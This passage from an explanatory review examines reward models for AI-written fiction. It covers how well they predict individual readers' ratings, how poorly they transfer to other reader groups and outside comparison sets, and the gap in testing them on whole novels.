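They came closer to predicting individual readers' ratings in a small experiment with 100 story-aspect pairs. Two people read each story, rated that aspect and supplied a keyword of their own. With the keyword, the system's correlation with their ratings was 29.2% higher than that of a model without keywords. If the model without keywords was near its usual correlation of 0.27, the system's correlation would be about 0.35.

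This method can't predict whether a reader will like a story they haven't read, because the reader chooses the keyword after reading the story. The keyword may also reveal the reader's opinion, since an answer like "plot hole" is already a criticism of the plot.

As described earlier, Marco and colleagues trained a separate model for each reader. Their results suggest that some differences in taste are predictable, but do not show how much a personal reward would improve the stories a reader receives.

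### When other readers judge

A reward model trained on one group's preferences may be of little use for another group. Fein and colleagues tested their Reddit-trained model with 46 crowdworkers from the United States and Britain. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the researchers paired the stories that the reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt. Between 10 and 13 crowdworkers compared each pair, and they preferred the higher-scoring story only 56.4% of the time.

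That is a small effect for such an extreme comparison. The highest and lowest of 64 normally distributed scores are about 4.7 standard deviations apart on average. If readers' liking is also normally distributed, a 56.4% preference across that gap implies a correlation of only about 0.05 between the model's score and one reader's liking. Either the crowdworkers had very little shared taste in these stories, or the model had not learned what they liked. Fein and colleagues do not report how much the crowdworkers agreed with one another, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

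They also tried the model on five outside sets of writing comparisons, with these results:

| Comparison set | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Style Mimic | 301 | 66.8% |
| LM Arena | 1,959 | 53.8% |
| Synthetic Mirror | 1,122 | 50.2% |
| LAMP | 1,210 | 47.8% |
| Art or Artifice | 144 | 47.2% |

Four of the five results are close to chance. Xia and colleagues found a similar failure in the other direction. A reward model trained largely on experts' edits and judgments of AI writing picked the best of their four stories only 24.0% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

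Neither result can be attributed to taste alone, because the texts differed as well as the readers. Fein and colleagues trained their model on complete stories written by people, while the outside sets consist mostly of edited, machine-written drafts. A better test would have Reddit users and expert writers judge the same pairs, train one model on each group's choices, and test both models on both groups' choices.

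Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon tested a fine-tuned AI that had learned from famous authors' books instead of readers' preferences. Lay readers had an estimated 70% probability of preferring its writing to the human imitators', a stronger preference than MFA readers showed. Training on admired writing can therefore produce prose that pleases readers who disagree about other AI prose, at least in short passages.

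### From short stories to novels

The teams of Fein, Xia, Joshi and Liu all worked with short fiction. Li, Lei and colleagues trained their writing system on excerpts from published novels, up to 2,000 characters long, with summaries of the plot and cast. None of the five teams trained or tested a reward model on a complete novel.

Some of the labels collected by Spangher, Huang and colleagues, such as book deals, concern whole books. But a model might predict a deal from a book's genre or opening chapters without judging how the story develops. The model trained on the Dutch survey also dealt with novels, but it predicted how literary they were rather than how good they were.

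A developer could use a reward model for short stories to score a novel one chapter at a time. The total score might be high for a book whose chapters each have a clever twist, even if the twists contradict each other. To check this, researchers would need to compare the chapter scores with the judgments of people who had read the whole book.
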